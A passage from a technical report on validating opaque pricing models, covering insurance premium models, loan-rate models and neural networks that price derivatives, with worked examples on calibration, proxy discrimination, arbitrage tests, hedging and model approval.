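Wüthrich fitted models to 610,206 French motor liability policies and tested them on another 67,801. Charging everyone the same rate gave a deviance of 47.97 (in hundredths), a GLM gave 45.44, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, gave 44.37. The PIN scored 44.62, which closed 77% of the gap between the GLM and LightGBM. When Wüthrich resampled the test policies, the remaining gap was about four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

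The GLM in that test had no interaction terms, so a more carefully built GLM would have narrowed the gap. Richman and colleagues found that a GAM without interactions closed 26% of the gap on the same test policies. The PIN result comes from averaging ten networks. A typical single network, which is easier to inspect, closed about 64% of the gap.

Krúpová and colleagues used 2012–2021 data on French accidental damage cover. The EBM with pairs reduced the severity error by 0.6% compared with a GLM, slightly more than XGBoost did, and the three models were almost level on frequency. Their GLM was unusually strong because it took its age bands and other groupings from an EBM. One of the significance tests for severity ranks the GLM above XGBoost, although XGBoost had the lower error. It therefore seems safest to treat these models as tied.

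Deprez and colleagues got the opposite result for frequency, with the GLM clearly beating XGBoost on both French and Belgian data. Wüthrich's boosted trees beat a GLM on the same French dataset. Deprez and colleagues took their XGBoost settings from an earlier study without tuning them, which probably explains much of the difference. They also tried TabPFN, a network that other researchers had trained on millions of artificial datasets. It did worse than the GLM on frequency but was competitive on severity.

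| Data | Error measure | Boosted trees compared with GLM | Interpretable model compared with GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French liability, frequency (Wüthrich; Richman and colleagues) | Poisson deviance | −2.3% | PIN −1.8%, GAM −0.6% |
| French accidental damage, frequency (Krúpová and colleagues) | Poisson deviance | 0.0% | EBM with pairs −0.1% |
| French accidental damage, severity (Krúpová and colleagues) | Gamma deviance | −0.4% | EBM with pairs −0.6% |
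| French liability, frequency (Deprez and colleagues) | Poisson deviance | +16% (untuned) | Not tested |
| Belgian liability, frequency (Deprez and colleagues) | Poisson deviance | +6% (untuned) | Not tested |
| French liability, severity (Deprez and colleagues) | Gamma deviance | −9% (untuned) | Not tested |

The gamma deviance is the equivalent measure for claim sizes. The 9% gain in the last row is weak evidence, because results varied widely between parts of the data and one outlier had a large influence.

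*Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) suggests that even a 1% fall in deviance may be worth a lot of money across a large portfolio. That is plausible, but the value depends on which customers the old model misprices and what competitors charge them. In Wüthrich's test, LightGBM's advantage over the PIN came mainly from the one-third of policies with the highest predicted claim frequency. An insurer that sells mostly to low-risk drivers would gain much less from switching to LightGBM.

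### Rudin's argument and the case for some opacity

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. As Laub and colleagues summarise the argument, a separate explanation only approximates the black box and can misrepresent how it reaches its predictions. Rudin also argues that, with well-prepared data and meaningful inputs, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as a black box, and may be more accurate because its builders can find and fix mistakes more easily. Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of models that predict reoffending, in which the interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes.

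The opposing view is that accuracy benefits customers as well as insurers. Suppose two drivers have expected costs of £400 and £600, and a simple model estimates £500 for both. The safer driver overpays by £100 a year, even though the model is easy to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that better performance can justify limited explainability if the firm has adequate safeguards, because better performance may help the firm manage risk and serve its customers.

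The disagreement depends largely on how much more accurate a black box is than a carefully built interpretable model. In the motor tests above that included both kinds, the best interpretable model was at most about 0.5% behind the boosted trees. This supports Rudin's position, at least for ordinary motor insurance. An insurer should start with an interpretable model and use a black box only if the gain in accuracy justifies it.

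However, these datasets have only about nine inputs, all meaningful to an underwriter. The results may not carry over to second-by-second driving data or photographs of roofs, where meaningful inputs are much harder to define.

### Testing error, calibration and ranking

None of these comparisons tested a model on a later year than the ones it was trained on. An insurer needs to run this test because it will use the model to set future prices. For example, it could train the model on policies from 2021 to 2023 and test it on policies from 2024, since most of the 2024 claims should have settled by now.

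If repair costs rose by 12% between the training and test periods, every model will predict too little. The validator should report that error, then scale each model's predictions to match total claims and compare the models again. The second comparison shows which model better separates high-risk customers from low-risk ones.

Calibration means that predicted and actual claims agree on average. In Wüthrich's test, LightGBM predicted 7.38 claims per 100 years of cover and the actual figure was 7.35, a difference well within the chance error of 0.14. But errors for different policies can cancel out in the total. The validator should sort policies by predicted cost, divide them into ten groups with equal time insured, and compare predicted with actual claims in each group. The same comparison by age, region, vehicle type and sales channel shows whether one segment is subsidising another.

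A double-lift chart compares two models where they disagree most:

1. For each test policy, divide the new model's prediction by the old model's.
2. Sort the policies by this ratio and split them into groups with equal time insured.
3. Plot both models' average predictions and the actual average cost for each group.

Suppose that in the group where boosted trees undercut the GLM most, the GLM predicts £500, the trees predict £400 and the actual cost is £420. The trees are closer, so most of the discount is justified. In Wüthrich's chart, LightGBM's predictions were more accurate than the PIN's at both ends, where the two models differed most.

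Many insurers also report a Gini score, which measures how well a model ranks customers by risk. A model that charges everyone the same scores 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1. LightGBM scored 0.367 and the PIN 0.357. The score should never be the only test, because it doesn't depend on the level of prices and doubling every premium would leave it unchanged.

### Stability after refitting and thin segments

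Richman and colleagues trained their network ten times from different random starting points, and the test error varied by only about 0.1%. This suggests that average accuracy is stable, but individual premiums could still differ between runs. If a refit raised half of the premiums by £20 and lowered the other half by £20, the overall error might hardly change, but customers would notice. The validator should also compare each customer's price across refits, as in the earlier example of the $1,420 premium.

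Interactions between factors need the same treatment. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) searched five splits of the French liability data for pairs of factors whose effects depend on each other. Eleven pairs appeared in at least four splits, including the pairs that two earlier studies had reported. For one disputed pair, a second model reproduced at most 21% of the pattern, and including the pair never significantly improved predictions on new policies. An insurer that wants to improve its GLM could start with pairs that recur across splits, such as driver age and claims history.

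Thin segments are hard to test because they produce few claims. The chance error in a count of claims, as a share of the count, is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so it is 20% for 25 claims and 5% for 400. At a frequency of 8% a year, it takes about 5,000 years of cover to produce 400 claims.

Models also differ in how they handle segments with few policies. Many boosted-tree programs require a minimum number of policies at each end point of a tree, which can group a rare vehicle with more common ones. Krúpová and colleagues say that an EBM preserves rare effects that other methods tend to smooth away. This helps if the effects are real, but the EBM may also preserve effects that are due to chance.

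### A boosted model that underprices camper vans

Suppose an insurer tests a GLM and a boosted-tree model on 100,000 one-year policies, 600 of which cover camper vans. The boosted trees have a 2% lower deviance overall. With both models, the insurer targets a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 70%, leaving 25% for expenses and 5% for profit, so it divides expected claims by 0.7 to set the premium.

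| | Whole portfolio | Camper vans |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 100,000 | 600 |
| Actual claims | £40,000,000 | £216,000 |
| Expected claims, GLM | £40,200,000 | £204,000 |
| Expected claims, boosted trees | £39,900,000 | £144,000 |
| Premiums, GLM | £57,429,000 | £291,000 |
| Premiums, boosted trees | £57,000,000 | £206,000 |
| Loss ratio, GLM | 69.7% | 74% |
| **Loss ratio, boosted trees** | **70.2%** | **105%** |

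At the boosted trees' prices, the insurer pays out £1.05 in claims for every £1 of camper van premium, before expenses. With expenses, it loses about £62,000 on these vans. They are a tiny part of the portfolio, but the low price will attract more of them. At 3,000 vans, the loss would be about £310,000 a year.

The result could be bad luck. The trees predicted 40 claims averaging £3,600, and the vans had 54 averaging £4,000. If the standard deviation of claim sizes equals their average, total claims have a standard deviation of about £32,000, so the £72,000 shortfall is 2.2 standard deviations. A shortfall that large would be unusual for a single segment, but a validator who checks 40 segments should expect to see one fairly often.

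The validator therefore needs evidence from other years. The developers retrain the trees three times, each time leaving out one of the three training years and predicting its claims. Across those years, the trees predict 120 camper van claims and 150 occurred, a gap of 2.7 standard deviations. The validator chose this segment before looking at those years, so chance is now a poor explanation. The developers find that the gap arises because the trees price camper vans with ordinary vans. Each end point must contain at least 2,000 policies, and the training data have only 1,800 for camper vans.

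The validator should approve the boosted trees on condition that the insurer prices camper vans with the GLM for now. The trees are a real improvement on the other 99,400 policies, but their good average result doesn't justify accepting a known underpricing of camper vans. The developers can try a lower minimum or a separate camper van factor, but they should test the fix on new claims because they have already seen the old ones. The insurer also has to keep monitoring the segment after approval.

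### Tests for proxy discrimination

A model can pass all these tests and still use a permitted factor as a stand-in for a banned one. Suppose women cost £300 a year to insure and men £400, whatever they drive, and women own 80% of the small cars and 20% of the large ones. Without sex as an input, either a machine-learning model or a GLM will predict £320 for a small car and £380 for a large one. The £60 difference looks like an effect of car size but comes entirely from sex.

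If the insurer has customers' sex on record and may lawfully use it for testing, it can fit a test model that includes sex, then average its predictions for each car over an equal mix of women and men. Both cars now come out at £350, which shows that car size was acting as a proxy for sex.

Burning Cost, a blog that promotes its own insurance pricing software, describes several other tests. Demographic parity compares average premiums between groups. Calibration by group compares predicted with actual claims within each group, and multicalibration repeats this for combinations of groups, such as older women in cities. In a test on 67,856 motor policies, the software flagged driver age as a proxy for gender. Because age predicts claims in its own right, the flag is a reason to investigate it but not enough to justify removing it.

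These tests can conflict. In the car example, women's average premium (before expenses) is £332 with the proxy and £350 without it. Their actual claims average £300, which is 90% of predicted claims with the proxy and 86% without it. Removing the proxy therefore improves parity but worsens calibration by sex. The insurer has to establish which kind of difference the law forbids before it chooses a test. Otherwise, it could report whichever test it passed.

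### Loan rates and the customers who decline

In a loan-rate model, the chance of default replaces frequency, and the loss on a default replaces severity. Most of the same tests apply, but the lender also has to account for the rate's effect on who accepts the loan.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on file, but 800 of them have a 2% chance of default and 200 have a 7% chance, which averages 3%. The safer applicants often have cheaper offers elsewhere. At an interest rate of 7%, 700 of the safer group and 190 of the riskier group accept, and the lender should expect 3.1% of them to default. At 9%, only 300 of the safer group accept but 180 of the riskier group still do, and the expected default rate rises to 3.9%. A model trained on loans made at 7% would underestimate defaults at 9%, even if it was perfectly calibrated on its own data.

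No test on loans accepted at the old rates can reveal this. The lender should record declined offers, model acceptance separately, and check calibration within each rate band. Where the law allows, it can also vary rates slightly at random for a small share of applicants to measure how acceptance and defaults respond to the rate.

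## Validating a neural network that prices derivatives

A validator can run a pricing network on any contract and compare the result with another reliable price, if there is one, but learns almost nothing from the network's weights.

### Networks with and without a reference method

For a pricing surrogate, the validator can get a reference price from the slow method, a kind of benchmarking that SR 26-2 accepts. A network trained on market prices has no such reference. Market quotes exist only for some strikes and maturities, can't cover future crises, and have a gap between the buying and selling price (the bid–ask spread).

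*Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2026) gives the history of both kinds. Researchers trained a network on S&P 500 futures options in 1994, and surrogates for models without a pricing formula followed in the late 2010s.

A surrogate also reproduces its reference method's mistakes. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) compared a network with two slow methods, a simulation and a numerical equation solver. For some long bonds with high coupons, the solver gave more conservative values than the simulation. The network's values stayed close to those from the simulation, which had supplied its training prices. This agreement showed that the network had learned to reproduce the simulation, but not which slow method was right.

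The validator can run the tests in this order:

| Test | What a failure looks like | Possible tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The bank holds contracts unlike the training cases | No position outside the tested range |
| Price error | A good average hides one badly priced group | A fraction of the bid–ask spread, with a tighter limit on bias |
| Sensitivities | Prices match but hedges lose money | A delta error that adds little to hedging losses |
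| Arbitrage | Prices imply a negative probability | Zero, apart from rounding, if other models use the prices |
| Stress | Prices look plausible in a crisis but are wrong | The bank switches to the slow method where errors grow |
| Retraining | Equally accurate networks value the book differently | A range smaller than the bank's limit for valuation error |
| Hedging | Results vary more than with a simple formula | Close to a benchmark hedge on the same paths |

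The examples below reuse the one-year call option from the Shapley example, with the share price and strike at $100, volatility at 20% and a zero interest rate. The option's Black–Scholes value is $7.97.

### Coverage of the training range

A network prices a new contract by interpolating between its training cases, so the validator first compares those cases with the bank's positions. The training cases should cover both the range of each input and the combinations of inputs found in those positions. For example, they may include 60% volatility and one-month options, but no one-month option at 60% volatility.

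*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) warns that many machine-learning techniques perform poorly near the boundary of the input range. This can affect many cases. If five inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, 41% of cases have at least one input in the outer tenth of its range (1 − 0.9⁵). A bank can reduce this problem by training the network on a wider range than its traders will use.

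Van den Berg measured how many training cases a neural-network surrogate needs to copy a simulation in which volatility reacts more to price falls than to price rises. With 1,000 sets of model parameters, the surrogate's error on new cases was 5.5 times the noise in the simulation. With 131,000 sets, the error fell to 1.07 times the noise, and most of the improvement came by about 10,000 sets. When cases were scarce, the network fitted its training cases much better than new ones, which is the usual sign that the training cases cover the possible inputs poorly.

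The test cases also cannot be too similar to the training cases. If a network has trained on 50 options from one day's volatility surface, pricing another option from the same surface is an easy test. *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2025) avoided this by testing its network only on surfaces not used in training.

### Average and worst-case price errors

Before setting a tolerance, the validator needs to know how accurate the reference is. A plain simulation of the example option with 100,000 paths has a standard error of about 4 cents, so it can't show whether a network is accurate to 1 cent. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a cent would take about 28 million paths, unless the bank uses a technique that reduces the noise.

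Van den Berg gives a more general formula for this noise. The network in that study predicts the whole probability distribution of the share's return, and the prices follow from the distribution. With N simulated paths, the typical noise in the simulated cumulative probabilities is:

√(1 ÷ 6N)

For 10 million paths, this noise is 0.000129, and the network's error was 0.000138, only 7% higher. But the study also adjusted each simulation to have the correct average, which lowers the noise. The network's error was about 45% above that lower level. Van den Berg suggests that a surrogate can replace the simulation once its error is within a small multiple of the noise throughout the region of interest. This seems a sensible test of how well the network copies the simulation, but a bank still has to convert errors in probabilities into dollars.

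The bank can start from the bid–ask spread when it sets the tolerance in dollars. If dealers quote the example option with a spread of 20 cents, the bank might accept a typical error of 5 cents. It should set a much tighter limit on the average signed error, because random errors partly cancel across a portfolio and a bias doesn't. For 10,000 such options, independent errors of 5 cents add up to about $5, while a bias of 5 cents adds up to $500.

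A low average error can also hide large errors for some inputs. In van den Berg's test, the error was largest for very short maturities and for parameters that made volatility shocks fade slowly. In the worst groups, the average error was still only about 1.7 times the noise, but in one case in a hundred the error exceeded roughly four to six times the noise. The validator should therefore report errors by maturity, strike and volatility, and examine the worst cases in each group.

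Some errors are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest errors in a sample to estimate how often still larger ones occur. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* applied it to a network that prices American put options, which the holder can exercise early. The estimates matched the true frequencies for error sizes exceeded in as many as 1 in 400 cases and as few as 1 in 10,000. Errors above the chosen threshold exceeded it by 3 cents on average. The method can't detect a fault in a range of inputs that the sample missed.

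A network can also estimate its own error. The one in *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility* (2026) outputs both an estimate μ of the logarithm of the price and an error scale s. Training minimises the average of:

log s + (y − μ)² ÷ 2s²

Here y is the logarithm of the simulated price. Always outputting a large s would reduce the second term but raise the first. The scale s includes the simulation's noise as well as the network's error. A validator can test s by checking that about 68% of the simulated values fall within one s of the estimate.

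### Errors in the sensitivities

A trader who sells the example option hedges it by holding delta shares, or about 0.54 of a share at the start. If the network gives a delta of 0.60, the trader holds too many shares and gains money when the share price rises and loses money when it falls. The validator can calculate the reference delta by running the slow method with the share price slightly higher and then slightly lower. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes most of the noise.

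To set a tolerance, the validator can use a bound that Noguer i Alonso proves. If the trader adjusts the hedge continuously, the typical hedging error is at most the error in the starting price plus:

√( E ∫ S²σ² (Δ − Δ̂)² dt )

Here S is the share price, σ its volatility, Δ the correct delta and Δ̂ the network's delta, and E is the average over possible paths. For the example option, a steady delta error of 0.01 contributes about $0.20 (100 × 0.2 × 0.01) to the hedging error over the year. A bank that accepts a hedging error of 2% of the option's value, or $0.16, therefore needs deltas accurate to about 0.008.

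In Noguer i Alonso's June 2026 study, networks trained only on Black–Scholes prices had a typical delta error of 0.075. On the example option, that would cause a hedging error of about $1.50, or 19% of the option's value. The typical error in gamma, the rate at which delta changes with the share price, was 0.0197, about as large as the example option's true gamma of 0.0198. This comparison is rough because the test included options with only 18 days left, which can have much larger gammas. The networks were small and had only 1,200 training cases, so a bank's network should do better, but the bank can't tell from price errors alone whether it does.

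### A one-cent error and a negative probability

Suppose the network prices calls with strikes of 99 and 101 exactly, and overprices the call with a strike of 100 by 1 cent, or 0.13%:

| | Correct price | Network's price |
|---|---|---|
| C(99) | $8.4357 | $8.4357 |
| C(100) | $7.9656 | $7.9756 |
| C(101) | $7.5153 | $7.5153 |
| **C(99) − 2C(100) + C(101)** | **$0.0198** | **−$0.0002** |

The last row shows the cost of buying the two outer calls and selling two of the middle one. This portfolio pays up to $1 if the share ends between $99 and $101, and nothing otherwise. Its payoff is never negative, so its cost can't be negative in a consistent market. The correct cost in dollars is roughly the probability that the share ends within 50 cents of $100, which is about 2%. The network's prices give the portfolio a slightly negative cost, which implies a negative probability.

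Nobody could profit from a fiftieth of a cent after trading costs. The harm comes when another model uses these prices. Banks value many complex derivatives with a local volatility model, which works out from option prices how volatile the share must be at each price and date. With a zero interest rate and strikes $1 apart, its formula is approximately:

local volatility² = 2 × (rise in C per extra year of maturity) ÷ (K² × [C(K−1) − 2C(K) + C(K+1)])

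At a strike of 100, the correct prices give the correct result, 20%. If the middle price is half a cent too high, the result is 28%. If it is a full cent too high, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) gives this sensitivity as the reason small leftover violations matter so much in this application.

With strikes $5 apart, the same portfolio costs about $0.49, and a 1-cent error hardly matters. The validator should therefore test at the closest spacing that any other model uses. Two similar tests check that a call does not become more expensive as its strike rises, and that a longer call on a share that pays no dividends is not cheaper than a shorter one.

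Published tolerances vary widely. Noguer i Alonso counts a breach only above 0.0001, which allows for rounding. A network that mapped volatility curves to whole surfaces of option prices still failed the three-strike test at about 20% of grid points. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) allowed $0.05, partly because of the smallest price step in its data, and required two failures in a row. A $0.05 tolerance seems too lenient for a network that feeds a local volatility model, since the portfolio above is worth only $0.02.

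The validator should also run the arbitrage test on prices known to be free of arbitrage. In Rodriguez Manzi (2026), *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, the correct surfaces came from a standard arbitrage-free model but still failed the test at about 8.6% of points. The test checked the curvature of squared volatilities, which is only a simplified version of the condition on prices. A network that fails such a test at 8.6% of points may therefore have no fault.

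### Prices outside the training range and in a crisis

A network still returns a smooth, plausible price for inputs outside its training range, so users cannot tell from the price alone that it may be wrong. If the network is a surrogate for a slower pricing method, the validator can run that method at volatilities of 70%, 80% and 100% and record where the network's error exceeds the tolerance. The scenarios should also change several inputs at once, for example by cutting the share price by 30% while doubling volatility. The bank can then set its system to use the slower method beyond the tested limits.

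Accuracy declines faster in some networks than in others. In the catastrophe-bond study, the network was about as accurate near the edges of its training range as elsewhere, but according to the study, simulation can still be preferable for a single valuation outside that range. Van den Berg does not certify the option surrogate outside its training range.

A network trained on market prices has no slower pricing method to fall back on. The validator can instead withhold some quotes from training and check whether the network recovers them, as Zhang and Lee (2026) did in *Neural Networks Learning the Radon–Nikodym Derivative*, a September 2026 draft. They generated possible paths for the S&P 500 from its past returns. Their network gives each path a positive weight based on features such as its volatility and largest one-day move. It learns weights that make the weighted average payoffs match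 quoted option prices.

Zhang and Lee fitted the network to strikes near the index level and tested it on more distant strikes hidden from it, on 164 days in 2025. The typical error was 2.7% at the fitted strikes and 29.8% at the hidden ones. For calls with strikes about 18% above the index, it was 49.5%. Even at the fitted strikes, only 15.9% of the network's prices fell inside the quoted bid–ask spread. A simpler method that chose the weights without a network had a slightly lower error at the hidden strikes, 27.2%.

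More training would probably not have helped much. Prices near the index level contain little information about extreme moves. For about one in six daily surfaces, no set of weights on the historical paths could match the fitted quotes exactly.

Complex contracts are a harder case. A forward-start option gets its strike from the share price on a later date, so its value depends on how prices on two dates are related. Zhang and Lee used artificial markets in which they knew the right price, and fitted three methods to the same ordinary options:

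| Method | Error in a market with jumps | Error in a market with random volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each maturity | +117% | +105% |
| Simple weights on whole paths | −24% | +31% |
| Network weights on whole paths | +0.3% | +23% |

All three methods had fitted the same quotes, so a good fit to ordinary options is little evidence that a forward-start price is accurate. Adding one forward-start price to the fitting data brought both whole-path methods within 1%. A validator should look for at least one outside price for each type of contract the bank holds. If there is none, the bank can compare several models, but they may all be wrong in the same way.

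### Retraining the network

If the bank retrains the network with the same data, code and random starting point, it should get the same network, apart from rounding. Changing the starting point will produce a different network, so the validator also needs to know how much the derivative values change.

As with premium models, comparing average errors isn't enough. Suppose eight retrained networks are equally accurate on the test cases, but their valuations of the bank's actual book range from $49.9 million to $50.2 million. That $300,000 range is too wide if the bank's limit for valuation error on the book is $250,000. The bank could average the eight networks or add training cases similar to its largest positions. Before replacing the old network, it should also calculate how much the book's value will change, so that nobody mistakes the change for a trading profit.

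A validator who checks only whether results repeat across training runs may prefer the less accurate result. Zhang and Lee hid the distant strikes from a network in two artificial markets. In the market with random volatility, the network's average error at the most distant strike was 15%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over six training runs. In the market that moved only by jumps, the standard deviation was 7 points, but the average error was 154%.

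### Hedging results over time

In a hedging test, the bank simulates selling an option at the network's price and hedging it daily with the network's delta, then records the profit or loss at expiry. It repeats this over many past or simulated periods. A hedging test on past data compares the network with the market, unlike the Basel profit-and-loss test, which compares two of the bank's own systems.

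Even a hedge with exact deltas leaves some profit or loss, because the trader adjusts it only once a day. For the example option, the standard deviation of that profit or loss is about $0.44. It rises to about $0.47 with delta errors of 0.008, which most banks could accept, and to about $1.56 with errors of 0.075. The tolerance should therefore be set relative to a hedge with exact deltas on the same paths, for example by allowing a standard deviation at most 10% higher.

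Some models learn the hedge directly, without first calculating a price. Researchers at JPMorgan developed the best-known version, deep hedging, which uses neural networks. Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *X Hedging*, replaced the networks with boosted trees to make the hedges easier to explain. They simulated 30-day options with daily hedging and trading costs of 0.1%. Scaled to a share price of $100, the standard deviations of the final profit or loss were:

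| Hedging method | Call | Put |
|---|---|---|
| Black–Scholes delta adjusted for trading costs | $0.56 | $0.42 |
| Neural networks | $0.59 | $0.61 |
| Boosted trees | $0.58 | $0.46 |

The old formula had the smallest standard deviation in both cases. The comparison favoured it because the simulated market followed the Black–Scholes assumptions, and because the other two methods were trained to reduce the squared results in the worse half of outcomes rather than the standard deviation. The trees needed less data than the networks. With 20,000 training paths instead of 200,000, the trees' hedges stayed close to the formula's, but the networks' hedges often did not, particularly at extreme share prices.

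The experiment also showed how a hedging test can miss a fault. In the first days of the option's life, both learned methods gave poor hedges for very high and very low share prices. Few simulated paths reached those prices that early, so the poor hedges barely affected the test results. A validator needs to test such prices separately.

Aaslund and colleagues then added sudden jumps to the share price and removed trading costs. The standard deviation was $1.98 for the trees and $1.89 for a benchmark formula designed for jumps, and the worst losses were $68 and $70 respectively. Most of this risk comes from hedging a jump with shares alone, so the validator shouldn't attribute it to the trees. The bank would need to trade other options to hedge it.

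The case for better explanations is weaker than the case for using less data. Each model in the experiment, whether a tree model or a neural network, has only the share price as input, so one chart per day shows its whole strategy. The trees' hedges also move in steps, so a tiny price change can trigger a trade. The published charts smooth out these steps, so a validator should ask for the unsmoothed versions.

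### Sensitivity training, shape constraints and correction models

Developers can prevent some of these failures when they design the network. One way is to train it on sensitivities as well as prices. Noguer i Alonso's networks minimise:

price error + λ × (delta error + vega error)

Each error is squared and scaled, and λ sets how much the sensitivities count. At λ = 0.003, vega improved as described earlier, and the typical delta error fell by 15% to 0.064, still eight times the tolerance worked out above. Gamma, which was not part of the training, improved by 48% in one run and got 73% worse in another. In a separate run with λ = 0.05, the gamma error was three times that of a network trained on prices alone, and delta was slightly worse too. A desk that needs gamma should include it in the training.

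Training on sensitivities did not reduce arbitrage in the experiment with whole surfaces, where the share of points that failed the three-strike test went from 20.1% to 20.9%. Developers have to address arbitrage separately, either by penalizing it during training or by using a structure that makes it impossible.

A penalty adds up the breaches and includes the total in the error that training minimises. *Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) gives a version with three parts, for maturity, strike order and the three-strike test. For strike order, it is:

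Σ max(0, [C(K₂) − C(K₁)] ÷ [K₂ − K₁])

The sum covers neighbouring strikes K₁ < K₂, and is zero if no call costs more than the call at the next lower strike. Penalties reduce breaches but don't rule them out, and they can make prices less accurate. Rodriguez Manzi found that a penalty improved accuracy and consistency for some networks on artificial data. On real data for options on an S&P 500 fund, it reduced breaches but increased the error for every type of network tested.

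Van den Berg's surrogate builds the distribution of the share price from bell curves with positive weights, so it cannot produce negative probabilities. Zhang and Lee's positive path weights have the same effect. This guarantee covers one maturity at a time. Van den Berg's structure does not ensure that a longer option is worth at least as much as a shorter one, so the validator still has to test that.

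The third approach is to keep a known formula and let the network learn only a correction. Reghai, Tarsissi and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula*, did this for SABR, a model with random volatility that is common in interest-rate markets. Hagan's formula gives a quick approximation of the volatility to use in the Black–Scholes formula, and the network adjusts it:

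corrected volatility = Hagan's volatility × (1 + 0.95 × tanh(network output))

For a strike 20% below the current price, for example, Hagan's formula gives a volatility of 18.4% and a simulation gives 17.2%, so the network should learn to lower the formula's result by about 7%. On test cases, the corrected formula had a typical error of 0.32 percentage points of volatility, compared with 0.84 for a network that learned the volatility directly. Part of the gain came from extra inputs based on the model's geometry, without which the error was 0.41.

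A network that corrects Hagan's formula is easier to review because the validator can plot the correction on its own. If the correction is usually below 10% but reaches 60% for some contracts, either the formula or the network has a problem with those contracts. The 95% limit on the correction gives little protection, because the network could still change a volatility of 20% to anything between 1% and 39%. A bank could choose a tighter limit, but the model would then be wrong wherever the formula needs a larger correction.

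Reghai and colleagues also tested the corrected prices for arbitrage and found no breaches, but they used only one set of SABR parameters. A bank would have to repeat the test for the parameters in its own book, and again whenever it recalibrates the model.

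## Documenting, approving and controlling a model that cannot be fully explained

After the validator finishes testing, a manager or committee must decide whether the firm may use the model, and on what terms. Most approvers can't examine a neural network themselves, so they depend on the model's documentation.

### What the approver needs to read

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies devote two sentences to documentation and don't list what it should contain. The CBUAE's *Model Management Standards*, a 2022 rulebook from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, is more useful here. It covers every bank in the country and expressly includes pricing models. At a minimum, the development file must cover:

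- the model's owner and key dates
- its importance to the bank and its expected use
- the data, the method and the main choices the developers made
- assumptions, weaknesses and limits
- any expert judgement
- the effect of switching to the model, and the plan for doing so

For a black-box model, the approver also needs to know why the developers rejected a simpler model, which tests the model failed, what the explanation methods can and can't show, and what will replace the model if it stops working. The failed tests matter most, because without a record of them the approver has no basis for setting limits.

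The CBUAE requires validators to grade each finding by how uncertain it makes the model's output, regardless of how much money is at stake. This stops a developer from calling a serious fault minor because the portfolio is small. Validators must also judge clearly whether the model is suitable, not just describe its features and test scores.

### A filled-in entry for a pricing network

Suppose a bank wants to use a neural network to value knock-out call options, which become worthless if the share price falls to a set level (the barrier). The network is a surrogate for a slow simulation. A short version of its file might look like this:

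| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Values and hedges for knock-out calls on 40 European shares, including values in the accounts |
| Prohibited use | Other products; capital calculations |
| Owner | Head of equity derivatives |
| Size and tier | 20,000 positions worth €400 million; Tier 1 |
| Training data | 2 million prices from version 5.1 of the slow method |
| Simpler options rejected | Slow method alone: needs about 6,700 processors to update the book every 15 minutes. Interpolating between stored prices: typical error of 0.9%, against 0.1% for the network |
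| Tests passed | 10,000 new cases, with an average signed error of 0.01%; hedging results within 6% of the slow method's |
| Tests failed | Errors of up to 4% for options with less than seven days left |
| Explanation evidence | Values moved in the expected direction in 400 what-if tests. Shapley values divide a daily gain among the inputs but can't show whether the value is right |
| Limits | Book of up to €500 million; seven days to three years left; volatility from 10% to 60% |
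| Fallback | Slow method on 320 rented processors, which takes 5.2 hours |
| Next review | In 12 months, or as soon as the network breaches a trigger |

One run of the slow method takes a minute. Each position needs five runs, one for the value and four for its sensitivities to the share price and volatility, so the whole book takes 6 million processor-seconds.

The approver should question the reason for rejecting the slow method. If the desk needed new values only once a night, the 320 rented processors would be enough and the bank would not need the network. The case for the network therefore depends on whether updates every 15 minutes are worth the extra model risk, and the head of the desk should have to show that they are.

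### Approve, limit, use as a challenger or refuse

The trading desk benefits from a quick approval, so it should not control the decision. The CBUAE requires banks to have a model oversight committee with most members from outside the business lines. If business and risk managers can't agree, senior management must decide and give its reasons.

Full approval makes sense when the tests cover everything the firm will use the model for and the firm would notice an error quickly, but few black-box models meet both conditions.

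**Approval with limits** suits the knock-out network. The bank can keep using the slow method for options with less than seven days left, since the network failed on those. The €500 million cap means an overall error of 0.5% would misstate the book by at most €2.5 million. The bank should build these limits into its systems, because a busy trader can easily forget a condition in a committee's minutes.

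**Using a model only as a challenger** makes sense when the model seems accurate but the firm can't yet justify its prices to customers. The IAIS suggests the same for insurers. The firm collects evidence on new cases without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. However, if only the challenger would have accepted an applicant, a lender won't learn whether that applicant would have repaid.

The approver should refuse a model when it fails at its main use, when nobody can check its output within a reasonable time, or when the firm has no fallback. The approver should also consider what the firm would use instead. Refusing the knock-out network for its 0.1% error would make little sense if the desk then went back to interpolation, which has an error of 0.9%.

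A committee may be tempted to approve a model with conditions when it should refuse it. Conditions such as "improve documentation" achieve little unless a named person has to meet them by a deadline and the approval ends automatically if they are not met.

### The FSI paper's case for limited exceptions

A firm is likely to give a high risk rating to a hard-to-explain model that it uses for something important. That rating brings more frequent and intensive checks, many of which assume that someone can explain the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, because the guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

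It is reasonable to check uncertain models more closely. But when a model can't meet the requirement however hard its developers work, the guidelines effectively ban it, even though no supervisor has openly decided to do so.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors first make developers justify choosing a complex model, by comparing it with simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The exception would cover only models with a limited gap in explainability, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. The firm would also need safeguards, such as:

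- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, including tests by outsiders
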